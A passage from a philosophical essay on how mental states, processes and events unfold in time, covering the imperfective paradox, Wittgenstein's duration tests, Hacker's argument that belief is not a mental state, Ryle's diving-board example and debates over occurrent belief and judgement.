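We can also combine the results for a single instant. When Tom noticed the error, he knew the rules, was pondering the problem and was partway through working out the proof. By 2:30 he had pondered the problem and noticed the error, but he had not worked out the proof. This does not imply that he still had the error in mind at 2:30, because a person can notice something and then stop thinking about it.

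Tom was working out a proof at 2:30, and he did work one out, but the second fact does not follow from the first. If a fire alarm had sent him home at 2:50 and he had never gone back to the problem, he would still have been working out a proof at 2:30, but he would not have worked one out.

### The imperfective paradox

"Tom was pondering" entails "Tom pondered", but "Tom was proving the theorem" does not entail "Tom proved the theorem". Linguists call this the imperfective paradox, although it involves no contradiction. The difficulty is to say what the progressive means in a way that allows the first inference and blocks the second.

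*The Progressive in English* (Parsons 1989) reviews early attempts to say when a progressive sentence is true. The logicians Dana Scott and Richard Montague proposed that it is true at an instant if the plain sentence is true at every instant in some period around it. On that account, anyone who is building a house has already built one. Michael Bennett and Barbara Partee replied in 1972 that a plain sentence could be true of a whole period without being true of each instant in it. On their account, Tom was working out a proof at 2:30 because 2:30 falls within a longer period in which he worked one out.

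That works for Tom if he finishes the proof. But if the fire alarm stops him first, there is no such period, and the account wrongly implies that he was not working out a proof at 2:30. Vendler's time schema for accomplishments has the same problem, because it places the moment inside the period in which the person completed the task.

David Dowty's solution uses what he called inertia worlds, which are possible worlds that match the actual one up to the time in question and then continue in the way most compatible with the past. On this account, Tom was working out a proof if he finishes it in all of these worlds. The fire alarm doesn't change that, because it interrupts the normal course of events.

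However, people can be in the middle of something they won't finish even if events take their normal course. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Frank Vlach, a man is crossing the street when a truck is centimetres away and cannot stop. Normally, the truck would hit him, yet he was crossing the street. Similarly, a weak student may be working out a proof even if students like him normally give up. Parsons adds that the actual world must sometimes develop normally, in which case it is itself an inertia world. Every progressive sentence true at such a time would then have to come true in the plain form, which brings back the original problem.

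Parsons's own approach keeps to the actual world and allows that there are events that never reach completion. He writes Hold(e, t) when an event e is under way at time t, and Cul(e, t) when it culminates at t. Leaving out the details of subject and object, the two sentences about Tom become:

- Tom was working out a proof: for some event e of working out a proof and some past time t, Hold(e, t).
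- Tom worked out a proof: for some event e of working out a proof and some past time t, Cul(e, t).

An event can hold at a time without ever culminating, so the first statement does not entail the second. The drawback of this approach is that an unfinished event requires an unfinished object. On Parsons's analysis, if Mary was drawing a circle, then there is a circle, perhaps an incomplete one, that she was drawing.

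This is easier to accept for a half-built house than for a proof. If the statement Tom was trying to prove was false, no proof of it could exist, and it is hard to see what an incomplete proof of it would be. We might say instead that he was only trying to work out a proof, but he would have described his afternoon in almost the same way if the statement had been true.

A classifier can still ask whether someone who stopped halfway would have done the thing, without settling which theory of the progressive is right. But that question depends on a verb form that implies completion, and the simple past does not imply this in every language. Bridget Copley and Heidi Harley, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, observe that many languages commonly use the simpler verb form even when the person never finished.

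### Noticing and deciding

*Verbs, Times and Objects* illustrates that noticing is momentary with the question "How long did you notice that for?", which has no sensible answer. On Filip's account, what happens at an instant is a transition from one condition to another, and these instants belong to time as speakers conceive of it, not as physicists measure it. Noticing can therefore still take time in the brain. Tom went from being unaware of the error to being aware of it. His visual system needed a fraction of a second to process the line, but he was not partly noticing the error during that time.

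Deciding takes more care because people use the word for several stages of one episode. Suppose Ruth considers from 4:00 to 4:20 whether to invite her uncle. At 4:20 she decides not to. She sticks to this until Friday, when she changes her mind.

Her deliberation was a process that lasted twenty minutes. At 4:10 she was deliberating and had no intention either way. She decided at 4:20 not to invite him. Her intention not to invite him was a state that lasted until Friday, including while she slept or thought about other things. In *Deciding*, Mele (2021) describes deciding to do something as "a momentary mental action of forming an intention". In his view, the intention arises in the act of deciding, so there is no gap between the decision and the state.

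Ruth's intention is also different from her having decided. Steward points out that when an achievement has occurred, we can always describe the person as being in a state of having achieved it. On Saturday Ruth is still someone who decided not to invite her uncle, but she no longer intends to leave him out. Having decided is logically permanent, while an intention can end at any time. The difference is easy to miss because "She has decided not to invite him" usually suggests that she still intends not to.

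In "It took Ruth twenty minutes to decide", the twenty minutes measure the deliberation, just as five hours measured Sam's climb. If the deliberation were part of the decision, deciding would be an accomplishment, and it would be odd to say that Ruth was halfway through it at 4:10. People can also decide with almost no deliberation. In *Deciding as Intentional Action*, Shepherd (2014) describes the basketball player Magic Johnson deciding not to take an open shot, rather far from the basket, with six seconds left in a 1987 NBA Finals game. Four seconds later, Johnson took a hook shot from much closer.

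Someone might still use "deciding" for everything from 4:00 to 4:20, which is also called "making up one's mind" and can reasonably be classified as an extended event. But the settling at the end has a different temporal shape and needs its own classification.

Philosophers disagree about whether settling what to do is itself something a person does. When Johnson took the hook shot, his intention to make that shot guided his movements. When he decided not to shoot, an intention to decide not to shoot could not have guided him, because he had not yet settled what to do. Shepherd calls this a control problem. Galen Strawson responds to such cases by treating most decisions as a kind of rational reflex, and Wayne Wu suggests that deciding is "the automatic culmination of an extended action". On Wu's view, we control our deliberation but do not directly control the decision that ends it. Shepherd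 defends the more common view that decisions are intentional actions, and argues that people control them through skilled deliberation and attention.

The test of duration cannot settle this dispute, because a momentary action has the same temporal shape as a momentary event that merely happens to someone. The test does show where to look for the control that Wu allows, since only the deliberation lasts long enough for Ruth to slow it down, redirect it or give it more thought.

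### Taylor's fruit cake

The pattern for processes allowed for a minimum length because of an objection from the philosopher Barry Taylor, who pointed out that the parts of a run are not all alike. In one fraction of a second the runner is lifting her left foot, and in the next she is putting it down. Taylor compared this with cutting up fruit cake, where the pieces are still fruit cake until they become very small, but a single sultana is not.

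Filip concludes that states are homogeneous and activities are not. A viewer cannot tell from a single frame of film showing someone with one foot raised whether he is walking, running or just lifting his foot. An activity such as walking takes some minimum time, which depends on the activity and the context. Esipova and colleagues, more cautiously, treat activities as homogeneous down to "a certain level of granularity".

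Steward agrees with Taylor about the parts of a run but denies that they matter here. Homogeneity in Vendler's sense concerns which inferences are valid. A woman who was running from noon to half past was running while she was lifting her left foot. Similarly, photosynthesis has different stages, but a plant that is photosynthesising all morning is photosynthesising in every part of the morning.

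Much of the disagreement arises because Steward's inference uses the progressive, while Filip discusses whether the plain predicate "walk" is true of each part. "He was walking during that tenth of a second" is true if the tenth of a second falls within a longer walk. "He walked in that tenth of a second" suggests that that interval contained enough movement to count as walking by itself, which it did not. The process pattern therefore needs a minimum length in the simple past but not in the progressive.

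Taylor thought that some processes avoided the problem, including falling, blushing and pondering. Every microsecond of a fall is plausibly a period of falling, but pondering seems more like running. Tom's hour included recalling a rule, trying out a case and staring at the page, none of which would have been pondering on its own. On Steward's account he was pondering throughout, so the worked example does not depend on whether Taylor classified "ponder" correctly.

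If, as Steward replies, Tom was pondering at every instant from 2:00 to 3:00, just as he knew the rules at every instant, then these inferences do not distinguish the process from the state. The two differ in that only his pondering had successive phases.

### Believing something for an instant

Steward holds that nobody can run for a single instant. Someone is running at an instant only because it falls within a period of running. She thinks the same is true of many states, and calls this temporal holism. In her view, whether such a state obtains at an instant normally depends on whether it obtains over a period that includes the instant.

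The opposing claim is that a state holds over a period because it holds at each instant of that period. On this view, Ruth believed all afternoon that her uncle was ill because she believed it at each instant of the afternoon. Soteriou accepts this for knowledge and belief, but not for certain conscious states. Both sides accept the inference from the period to its instants. They disagree about whether the instants explain the period or the period explains the instants, and the inference doesn't settle that.

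A belief held at exactly 2:17 and at no other time would illustrate the disagreement. If each instant independently settles whether someone believes something, it is hard to see what would rule out such a belief. Steward finds it nonsensical that someone might love a person for just an instant, and she thinks the same is arguably true of knowing or believing that Beijing is the capital of China. Her reason is that knowledge has to connect with a person's capacities and history. Remarks such as "For an instant I thought you were my brother" do not count against her, because "an instant" there means a short time, not a point with no length.

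She does not claim that all states are like this, and an example of Dowty's supports her caution. One frame of film can show that a book is on a table, but not that it is lying there, because it might be sliding across. A book can apparently be on a table at a single instant, but to lie there it must stay put for at least a short time.

Dowty thought that "know" and "believe" describe a potential that exists at any one moment as much as at any other. He drew on W. V. Quine's account of solubility, on which sugar is soluble at a given time if it would dissolve were it in water then. We could similarly say that Ruth believes at 2:17 that her uncle is ill if she would say so were she asked then. Whether she believes it at 2:17 then appears to depend only on how she is at that moment.

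But dissolving and answering a question both take time, so a tendency that vanished at the instant it appeared could never show itself. A defender of the instant-by-instant view can reply that the sugar's molecular structure makes it soluble at each instant, even if the structure is about to change. It is less obvious what could make it true that a person has a particular belief at one isolated instant.

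Steward's argument also has a gap, because a condition can depend on what happens at other times without itself lasting for any time. A car that accelerates steadily from rest to 60 miles an hour is doing exactly 30 at only one instant. Its speed at that instant depends on its position just before and just after, because speed at an instant is the limit of distance divided by time over shorter and shorter periods around it. Similarly, the link with capacities and history may show that belief depends on other times, but temporal holism requires the belief itself to last through some of them. It is still plausible that beliefs must last for some time, since a belief that lasted no time could not guide an action or lead to surprise.

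Suppose Ana and Beth both hear at noon that a bridge is closed, and they are exactly alike at that instant. Ana immediately has a stroke and loses the information, while Beth remembers it for years. If temporal holism is true of belief, Beth believed at noon that the bridge was closed and Ana did not, so a complete description of each woman at noon would not determine whether she believed it. An opponent could say that both believed it at noon and that Ana's belief ended immediately.

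## Testing by sleep, interruption and the stopwatch

Suppose Ruth had a headache from two to five and knew her sister's number for the same three hours. We can infer that she had the headache and knew the number at every instant of that period. The tests of duration therefore don't distinguish the headache from the knowledge, but they last in different ways. If Ruth had fallen into a dreamless sleep at four, she would have had a rest from the headache but would still have known the number.

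Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose later work influenced Ryle, returned to this difference many times. In *Zettel*, a collection of remarks published after his death, Wittgenstein (1967) calls the way a headache lasts "genuine duration". He never lists his scattered remarks as tests, but they suggest four questions to ask about any mental item.

**Could someone time it with a stopwatch?** A person listening to a fading note can start the watch when she first hears it and stop it when it has gone. Wittgenstein says in section 82 that nobody could measure the duration of knowledge, ability or understanding this way. Ruth may have known the number for six years, so knowledge does have a duration, but not a "genuine" one, which a person can follow as it happens. In section 81 he suggests that where there is genuine duration, we can ask someone to pay attention and signal when the picture or noise changes.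 He then wrote "not right" in the margin, because people cannot follow their own mental images with attention either.

In section 72 Wittgenstein contrasts states of consciousness with dispositions, which are tendencies or abilities, such as the brittleness of glass. He thinks they differ in that one cannot find out by spot-checks whether "they" are still going on, but it is unclear which of the two "they" are. Mole (2018), in *Wittgenstein on the duration and timing of mental phenomena*, takes them to be the dispositions, which can be hard to check when nothing triggers them. But Morelli (2018), in *Wittgenstein on dispositions as abilities*, reports another remark in which Wittgenstein says that we need tests to establish that some dispositions are still present. That favours taking "they" to be the states of consciousness, and so do examples. If a patient says at two o'clock and again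 at three that his tooth hurts, the pain may have stopped in between, whereas a pupil who says at both times that seven eights are 56 almost certainly knew it in between.

**Can distraction break it off?** Section 50 observes that we can disturb someone who is thinking or planning, but it is hard to see how we could disturb someone's intending. If the phone rings while Ruth is concentrating on the seating, her concentration breaks off, and she may resume it later. The call may also stop her from thinking about her intention not to invite her uncle, but she still has that intention.

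According to section 85, sleep does not interrupt a belief, because an interruption would be a period of not believing. Wittgenstein was describing what we count as ceasing to believe and, Morelli reports, did not regard this as a causal observation. Research on sleep would therefore not overturn it.

The table gives the results for six items. Understanding here means the lasting grasp of a rule, not the moment when someone says "Now I understand!"

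| Item | Can one time it with a stopwatch? | Do spot-checks show that it lasted? | Can distraction break it off? | Does dreamless sleep end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pain | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes, as something felt |
| An afternoon's low mood | Roughly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concentration on a task | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding a rule | No | Yes | No | No |
| Intending to do something | No | Yes | No | No |
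| Believing something | No | Yes | No | No |

The entry for distraction and pain is uncertain because when a good film takes someone's mind off a toothache, it is hard to say whether the pain stopped or she stopped noticing it. The results for low mood depend on whether one is classifying a bad mood or a depression. A friend's visit may lift a bad mood that returns when the friend leaves, but a depression can last for weeks that include some cheerful hours.

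These questions separate whatever occupies a person's waking mind from what she has whether or not she is awake, but they do not separate states from processes. Pondering has genuine duration, since we can time it, interrupt it and end it by falling asleep, but it is a process. If O'Shaughnessy was right that no experience is a state, the first three rows of the table may not contain any states. To find out whether something with genuine duration is a state, we still need the progressive and the question "What is she doing?"

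### Hacker's argument about belief

P. M. S. Hacker, one of the best-known interpreters of Wittgenstein, draws a much stronger conclusion from these tests. Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, argues that belief is not a mental state at all. He gives ten reasons, and the most important ones make up this argument:

1. Mental states are states of consciousness, which people are in only while they are awake.
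2. Sleep therefore ends a mental state, and distraction can interrupt one.
3. Neither sleep nor distraction ends or interrupts a belief.
4. So belief is not a mental state.

Hacker's central example is someone who has believed something for twenty years, perhaps since reading a report. If believing were like being cheerful, sleep would interrupt it every night, and she would have lost and regained the belief more than 7,000 times, which is absurd. Her belief would be intermittent only if she became convinced, changed her mind and was later convinced again. The report might have put her into a state of excitement for an hour or two, but Hacker denies that it put her into a state of believing for twenty years.

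Three of his other reasons do not depend on sleep. One is about how people find out about themselves. If someone asks Ruth whether she is anxious and she isn't sure, she may think about how she has been feeling and behaving. But if someone asks whether she believes her uncle is ill, she will think about the evidence that he is ill, not about herself.

Another reason is that beliefs are hard to count. A person can be in an anxious state and a despondent state at once, but not in indefinitely many states of mind. Yet someone who believes that a book cover is red also believes that it is not green, not blue and not yellow. Hacker finds no clear way to decide whether these are one mental state or several.

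He also points out that a believer must be right or wrong. If Ruth believes that her uncle is ill, she is right or wrong about that, but nothing similar follows if she is cheerful.

Some of the ten reasons are weaker because they rely on English idiom. Hacker notes that nobody asks "Are you still believing the story?" But the progressive is an unreliable guide, since speakers of some varieties of English use it freely with stative verbs. He also notes that nobody would answer a question about someone's mental state by saying he is "in a state of believing" something. This shows that the phrase is not part of everyday speech, which philosophers who use it can accept.

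### Two senses of "mental state"

The argument about sleep is valid, but it depends on the first premise. Hacker supports that premise with ordinary examples of states of mind, such as moods, bouts of emotion and concentration. For Vendler and Steward, a state is whatever a stative sentence reports, and that definition doesn't require the person to be awake. "Ruth believes that her uncle is ill" reports a state in this wider sense even while she is asleep.

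Hacker himself accepts that some states of a person, such as being healthy or penniless, last through sleep. So the sleep test shows only that belief is not a state of consciousness, and most people who call belief a mental state would agree with that.

Wittgenstein's followers also recognise the wider sense. Ahmed (2010), in *Are meaning, understanding, etc. definite states?*, quotes the philosopher Warren Goldfarb, who wrote that someone who understands a word is surely in a particular state, the state of understanding it. Goldfarb warned that anyone who rejected such talk altogether would "deny the undeniable".

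Wittgenstein had another reason to be wary of the word "state". In a passage of the *Philosophical Investigations* that Morelli discusses, he says that people who call knowing the alphabet a state of the mind are thinking of the state of an apparatus, perhaps the brain, that would explain what the person can do. We could then find out whether someone knew the alphabet either by examining the apparatus or by asking her to recite, and the two methods might give different results. We can use a stative sentence without assuming that any such apparatus exists.

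Hacker's opponents include Donald Davidson, John Searle and Timothy Williamson, who in 2000 called believing "the paradigmatic mental state". As Hacker sets out their case, "believe" is grammatically much like other stative verbs, and people acquire beliefs, keep them for a time and lose them. Beliefs also have content and help to explain sincere assertions and many kinds of action.

An example shows the appeal of this view. Ruth hears on Monday evening that her uncle is ill, sleeps well and phones the hospital on Tuesday morning, having learned nothing new overnight. It is natural to explain the call by a condition she was in all along, and to call that condition mental because it concerns how she takes the world to be. If we kept "mental state" for moods and the like, we would need another term for what Ruth's beliefs and intentions have in common, and they are as much part of her mind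 as her moods are. Williamson also argues that knowing is a mental state, but that dispute is about whether a mental state can depend on facts outside the person, and the sleep test has no bearing on it.

Once we separate the two senses, much of the disagreement is about the phrase "mental state". Some of it is not.

Hacker denies that every true description of a thing reports a state it is in. A lawn may be green, but nobody would say it was in a green state, although it may be in a well-kept one. Robinson remarks that talk of states is often little more than a variant of ordinary description, which conflicts with Hacker's view, at least if we extend the remark to all states. This disagreement hardly affects how we classify belief, because both accept that a belief lasts for a time without having phases.

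Beliefs are hard to count, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks of them as separate items inside a person, but not for Steward, who criticises that picture. A table that is three feet long is also more than two feet long and less than four, and we don't have to decide how many states of length it is in.

Hacker's point about being right or wrong would, if it worked, count against belief being a state in either sense. But some conditions can be correct or incorrect. A clock whose hands show ten past two, for example, is in a certain condition, and it is either right or wrong about the time. Hacker's point about how Ruth finds out what she believes is more convincing, and marks a real difference between beliefs and moods. But it concerns how she answers a question about herself, and a condition can last without phases however she finds out about it.

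One remaining disagreement does concern temporal shape. Hacker says that a person who has believed something for twenty years has believed it neither intermittently nor continuously. Vendler's pattern for states implies that she believed it at every instant of those years. Wittgenstein observed that people hardly ever say they have believed something "uninterruptedly" since yesterday. That may be only because it is usually too obvious to mention, which is also why it sounds odd to say that Ruth knew the number at 3:07. The word is useful for drawing a contrast, for example between a juror who believed throughout a trial that the defendant was guilty and another who changed her mind twice. If the second juror's belief was intermittent, as Hacker allows, it is hard to see why the first juror's was not continuous.

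### The boy on the diving board

Ryle used questions about timing to attack the theory that every voluntary action results from a volition, a separate mental act of willing. He imagined a boy who takes a high dive, and asked when the boy willed it. Mole quotes Ryle's possible answers: as the boy started up the ladder, as he took his first deep breath, when he counted to three but didn't jump, or only an instant before he jumped. Ryle also asked whether volitions can be sudden or gradual, and whether someone can perform two or seven of them at once, and he concluded that volitions are a myth.

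Mole objects that an awkward question does not show that its subject is mythical. Whether chickens or eggs came first is an awkward question, but both exist. If a question about timing fails, we need to know why before drawing any conclusion.

His objection is fair as a general rule, but Ryle had a further premise. The defenders of volitions held that willing is a conscious process and that people are bound to know when they are doing it. On their theory, the boy should be able to say when he willed the dive, just as he can say when he took a deep breath and when he counted to three. The argument is therefore much stronger against conscious volitions than against unconscious ones.

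### Six reasons why a timing question can fail

Mole identifies six reasons why Wittgenstein's questions about timing sound awkward. They can overlap, but each supports a different conclusion, so they make a useful checklist.

| Source of awkwardness | What to ask | What the failed question shows |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Would a rough answer do? | The word has no sharp boundaries |
| Outside factors | Does it depend on something beyond the time when it occurs? | One may be able to date it only afterwards |
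| Temporal parts | Must it follow a certain course? | Its first moments may not settle what it is |
| Dispositions | Does it consist in what the person could or would do? | It can last while nothing relevant is going on |
| Adverbial analysis | Does it consist in doing other things in a certain way? | There may be no further item to time |
| Moves outside the language game | Do the rules of the practice take any account of duration? | The process takes time, but its length is not part of the move |

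Vagueness is the least revealing. In one of Mole's examples, a woman knows a phone number from the time she looks it up until an announcement of lottery numbers makes her forget it. Her knowledge has a beginning and an end, but neither is precise to the nearest tenth of a second. Vagueness cannot be all that Wittgenstein had in mind, though, because he contrasted knowledge with impressions, and the word "impression" is vague too.

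Outside factors can prevent timing even when an event has precise boundaries. Nobody can know to start a stopwatch at the winning goal of a football match, because it is not yet clear that the goal will be the winner. Mole suggests that knowledge may similarly depend on later factors. If so, someone can know something before she can tell that she knows it. This would count against the view, associated with the philosopher Norman Malcolm, that a person who knows something can always know that she knows it.

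Some things need a certain course over time to be what they are. Wittgenstein wrote that we put love to the test, but not pain. We might say that a feeling passed too quickly to be true love, but nobody says that a feeling passed too quickly to be pain. Mole connects this contrast with the metaphysical distinction between enduring and perduring. Something endures if everything essential to it is present at each moment, and it perdures if it essentially has different parts at different times. On his reading, pain endures and love perdures. A pain can also grow and fade, and Wittgenstein speaks of attending to the course of his pains, so the contrast must be that a pain need not follow any particular course to be a pain.

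Mole applies this to emotions in general, but thinks some have to be judged case by case. A burst of joy on a sunny day may be complete from the start, while enjoying a triumph may require its parts to come in a certain order.

It can be unclear when a disposition ends. Wittgenstein imagined that he could do a calculation only while his pulse stayed above a certain level, and that the calculation took a minute and a half. Suppose his pulse will drop below that level at noon. If he had started at 11:58, he would have been calculating at 11:59 and would have finished thirty seconds later. If he starts at 11:59, he won't finish. So at 11:59 he could have been partway through the calculation, but he can no longer start it and finish before noon. To say how long an ability lasts, we need to specify which of these we mean. The same ambiguity affects a metal rod's ability to be forged as it cools,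 so it is not peculiar to minds.

On an adverbial analysis, a word such as "hoping" describes how someone does other things. Wittgenstein describes a man who expects a visitor at five. He checks his calendar, turns down another engagement, wonders whether the visitor smokes and imagines greeting him. On Mole's reading, expecting the visitor consists in doing things like these in an expectant way, with no extra process of expecting behind them. Someone who says "I hope you'll come" and is asked how long he has been hoping so may answer, "For as long as I've been saying so."

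An adverbial analysis has trouble explaining what an attitude is about. A man can pace up and down expectantly, but his pacing doesn't determine which friend he expects. Wittgenstein considered the proposal that the man expects whoever he names while pacing but, as Mole points out, people sometimes say the wrong name. The clergyman William Spooner is supposed to have ended a sermon by explaining that whenever he had said "Aristotle" he had meant "Saint Paul".

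The adverbial analysis also fits some cases better than others. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a man whistles because he hopes that a friend will come, although he isn't thinking of the friend as he whistles. It would be wrong to say that he stopped hoping when he began to whistle. If his whistling is cheerful because of the expected visit, it may be part of the hoping. But he would presumably still hope if he fell asleep in his chair, and a disposition explains that case more easily, since he does nothing in a hopeful way while asleep.

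Mole's last source depends on Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, a practice in which words get their meaning from rules of use. If a chess player says "I'm moving my bishop", it is odd to ask "How long are you moving it?" Her hand takes perhaps two seconds, but under the rules of chess the move is only a change from one square to another. Mole distinguishes falling outside the rules from breaking them. Moving a bishop like a rook is an illegal move, but a draughts piece made of ice that melts during the game hasn't made a move.

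He thinks understanding may be similar. A process with a measurable length may lead someone to understand a rule, but the process is not part of the practice in which we ask for reasons and judge whether thoughts are rational. On this view, Wittgenstein denied that understanding is a mental process without denying that it is a process or that it needs a mind.

Lin (2021), in *Wittgenstein on Understanding and Emotion*, takes the denial more literally. In Wittgenstein's example, one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and another suddenly says that he understands. He may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply recognised the series. He may also continue it without saying anything. Lin argues that none of these processes is the understanding, because someone could go through one of them and still not understand. For example, the formula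 might occur to a person who has never learnt algebra. Whether someone who goes through such a process understands depends on the context, including what the person has learnt before.

This suggests a simpler reply to Mole about understanding. By asking when and for how long someone understands, Wittgenstein may only be reminding us that we do not use "understand" as we use words for states of consciousness. This fits the stopwatch remark, which contrasts knowledge and understanding with impressions. The reply does not replace the whole checklist, because love and pain both have genuine duration on Wittgenstein's account of emotions and sensations, and we still need to explain why only love has to stand the test of time.

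The checklist also helps with the boy on the diving board. A defender of volitions could say that the boy willed the dive a fraction of a second before he sprang, and that vagueness prevents a more exact answer. But vagueness would not explain why the boy clearly remembers counting to three and doesn't remember willing anything. The defender could instead say that willing the dive is a disposition, being ready to make it, or give an adverbial analysis, on which willing the dive is making it willingly. Either answer explains why the question about timing fails, but gives up the separate act of willing that Ryle attacked.

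## Believing and judging: can a belief be an occurrence?

On Monday Ruth hears that her uncle is ill. On Tuesday, while she is waiting in a shop, his illness comes to mind. Philosophers often say that in such a case a standing belief becomes "occurrent". That sounds like a contradiction, because a belief has the temporal shape of a state, and states obtain rather than occur.

In the shop, Ruth may have recalled the news, judged again that her uncle was ill, or dwelt on his illness until she reached the counter. Recalling and judging happen at a moment, and dwelling on something is a process. Her belief is distinct from all of these, since it began on Monday and she had it all the way to the shop. The simplest account is therefore that her belief stayed the same and something else occurred. Anyone who calls the belief itself occurrent has to explain what "occurrent" adds.

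### Cook Wilson and Ryle on knowing

The idea that lasting knowledge has an occurrent form goes back to Aristotle. In *De Anima* he distinguishes three people we might call knowers of grammar. One can learn it, simply because she is human. Another has learnt it and can think about it whenever she wishes. The third is thinking about it now.

John Cook Wilson, who taught at Oxford until 1915, built his theory of knowledge around the third person. On Longworth's account, he held that factual knowledge is most fundamentally "apprehending", a conscious occurrence of which recognising is one form. He took what we ordinarily call knowledge, which lasts through sleep, to be a capacity to apprehend. He refused to define apprehending because he thought any explanation of it would presuppose it. He also called reasoning "the activity of knowing".

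Ryle held much the same view for years. In 1930 he wrote that "know" and "believe" ordinarily denote enduring conditions, but he also recognised acts, such as suddenly finding something out or thinking of Egypt at 12 o'clock. A person can know something for years and rarely think of it, just as she can own something and rarely use it. As late as 1945 he agreed that an intelligent reasoner "is knowing rules of inference". Four years later, in *The Concept of Mind*, he denied that there were any acts of knowing. Ruth may show that she knows her uncle is ill when she phones the hospital, sends flowers or leaves his name off a list. Ryle thought it a mistake to look for one special inner act that corresponds to this knowledge.

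Longworth finds Ryle's reasons inconclusive. Ryle compared knowledge with hardness, which also shows itself in many ways. A hard object resists being bent or dented, makes a sharp sound when struck and hurts anyone who walks into it. But the resistance explains the sound and the pain, so hardness has one primary manifestation. Apprehending might similarly be the primary manifestation of knowledge.

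Ryle has a better objection. If knowledge works through apprehending, Ruth must apprehend that her uncle is ill every time her knowledge guides her, and often she doesn't seem to. Longworth answers that a capacity can explain something even when its primary manifestation doesn't occur. Someone who can lift 50 kilograms exercises that capacity when she lifts 25, without first lifting 50. The comparison is imperfect, because lifting 25 kilograms is a lesser performance of the same kind, whereas sending flowers is not a lesser apprehension. Still, it shows that Ryle's objection needs a further premise about how capacities explain what people do.

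Even if Cook Wilson was right, standing knowledge is not an occurrence. When someone lifts a weight, the lifting occurs, but her ability to lift it does not. Similarly, an apprehending would be an exercise of Ruth's knowledge, which would remain a capacity that she had before and after. In Cook Wilson's theory, "knowing" refers to two things with different temporal shapes.

### Goldman and Price

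The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the distinction an influential form in 1970, in writing about wants. On his account, an occurrent want is an event or process in consciousness, and a standing want is a lasting disposition to have occurrent wants. For example, Ruth may have wanted for years to live by the sea, although she feels the want only now and then. Philosophers draw the same distinction for beliefs.

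On Goldman's definitions, occurrent and standing wants are different kinds of thing, so a standing want cannot become an occurrent one, just as a glass's fragility cannot become the event of its breaking.

The scheme also suits wants better than beliefs. A craving for coffee has a course one can follow, and it is more natural to call that craving a "want" than to call what happened to Ruth in the shop a "belief". H. H. Price, an Oxford philosopher who published a long study of belief in 1969, held that belief is a disposition and cannot be occurrent. On his view, whatever happens when a belief comes to mind is not a further case of believing.

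Price's conclusion agrees with the tests. Ruth could not answer "What are you doing?" with "Believing that my uncle is ill", and nothing about her belief began or ended at the counter. But the conclusion follows from temporal shape only if "occurrent" means happening or going on. Some philosophers apply the word to states, so they must mean something else by it.

### Conscious, manifested or active

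Gary Bartlett argued in 2018 that philosophers rely on the notion of an occurrent state without explaining it. He found two accounts in the literature. According to one, occurrent states are conscious states. According to the other, non-occurrent states are dispositions and occurrent states are manifestations of dispositions. Bartlett rejected both and proposed that occurrent states are active states.

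The first account overlooks the fact that a mental state can influence what someone does without being conscious. Suppose a driver is deep in conversation and slows down for a bend she knows well. Her belief that the road bends there presumably guides her, although she is not conscious of it. Her belief that Beijing is the capital of China plays no part in her driving. If "occurrent" simply meant "conscious", neither belief would be occurrent, and we could not use the term to mark a difference that matters for explaining her driving. The definition would also rule out unconscious occurrent states in advance, though whether there are any looks like a question for psychology.

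The second account fails because one thing can be both a manifestation and a disposition. When a child learns French, the ability she acquires manifests her capacity to learn languages, yet she keeps that ability while asleep. Ruth's belief about her uncle likewise manifests her capacity to learn from what people tell her, and it is a clear example of a standing state. The account also tends to shift the topic from her belief to what manifests it, such as a phone call or a passing thought, neither of which is a belief.

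Bartlett's own account avoids these problems and is compatible with classifying belief as a state. When someone takes a ladder from the shed and uses it, it remains the same ladder and does not become an event. Similarly, Ruth's belief can obtain all week and be active for only a few minutes. But Bartlett has to explain what counts as activity.

Change is not enough to make a state occurrent. Soteriou's *Content and the Stream of Consciousness* points out that states can change gradually, as when someone slowly forgets something or becomes more and more convinced of it. If Ruth's knowledge of an old address fades over a year, a process involving the knowledge is going on, but that hardly makes the knowledge occurrent all year. "Active" must mean something like influencing what the person thinks or does.

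Influence is too weak a criterion, though. Ruth walks confidently because she believes that the pavement will hold her, and all afternoon she avoids jokes about hospitals because she believes that her uncle is ill. If such background effects count, many of her beliefs are active for most of her waking life, and the distinction no longer separates what has come to mind from what has not. If they do not count, we need a principle that excludes them without again requiring consciousness. Requiring that the person be using the belief in a particular piece of reasoning or action may not exclude the pavement belief.

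The account also distinguishes two things in the shop example, a belief and a thought. The belief was active because it helped bring the thought to mind, and the thought was the event. Calling the belief "occurrent" in Bartlett's sense describes its role at that moment without reclassifying it as an event.

Longworth sketches another way for a state to be occurrent. In his view, events and activities can be occurrent, and so can a state that depends constitutively on one, meaning that the state could not exist without it. Seeing someone cross a road may qualify, since the crossing is itself going on. Knowledge of a fact can last through sleep because it depends only on the fact, which does not change, but it might take an occurrent form when it depends on something like speaking or imagining. Ruth's Monday belief is still not occurrent on Tuesday, because it existed before her thought in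 the shop and outlasted it, and so did not depend on it. At most, Ruth was briefly in a second state, that of having her uncle's illness in mind.

### Geach on judgement

Geach argued that a judgement is not spread over time as a spoken sentence is. Saying "My uncle is ill" takes about a second, and "uncle" comes before "ill". When Ruth judged in the shop that her uncle was ill, what she judged was complex too, since it concerned a particular man and a condition he was in. But she did not think first of the man and then of illness. Geach says that unless she grasped the whole together, she made no judgement.

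Geach's target was the psychologist William James, who supposed that the thought that a pack of cards is on the table lasts as long as the sentence expressing it and passes through phases in which successive parts of the thought are prominent. In a book they wrote together, G. E. M. Anscombe and Geach found this fanciful, because the thought would then need one part corresponding to "the" and another to "of".

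The argument shows only that a judgement has no temporal parts that match the words, which leaves open whether it has temporal parts of some other kind. Someone can suppose for ten minutes that a witness is telling the truth, and what she supposes is just as complex as what Ruth judges. We therefore cannot infer how long a mental item lasts from the structure of its content.

Soteriou fills the gap by going through Vendler's classes. If judging were an accomplishment, Ruth could begin to judge that her uncle was ill and stop halfway, without having judged it. But it is hard to say what she would have done by then. She cannot have set out to judge that he was ill, because someone who intends to judge this seems to have made up her mind already. She may have been considering the evidence, but that leads up to the judgement and is not part of it, just as reading the invitation was not part of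 noticing the typo.

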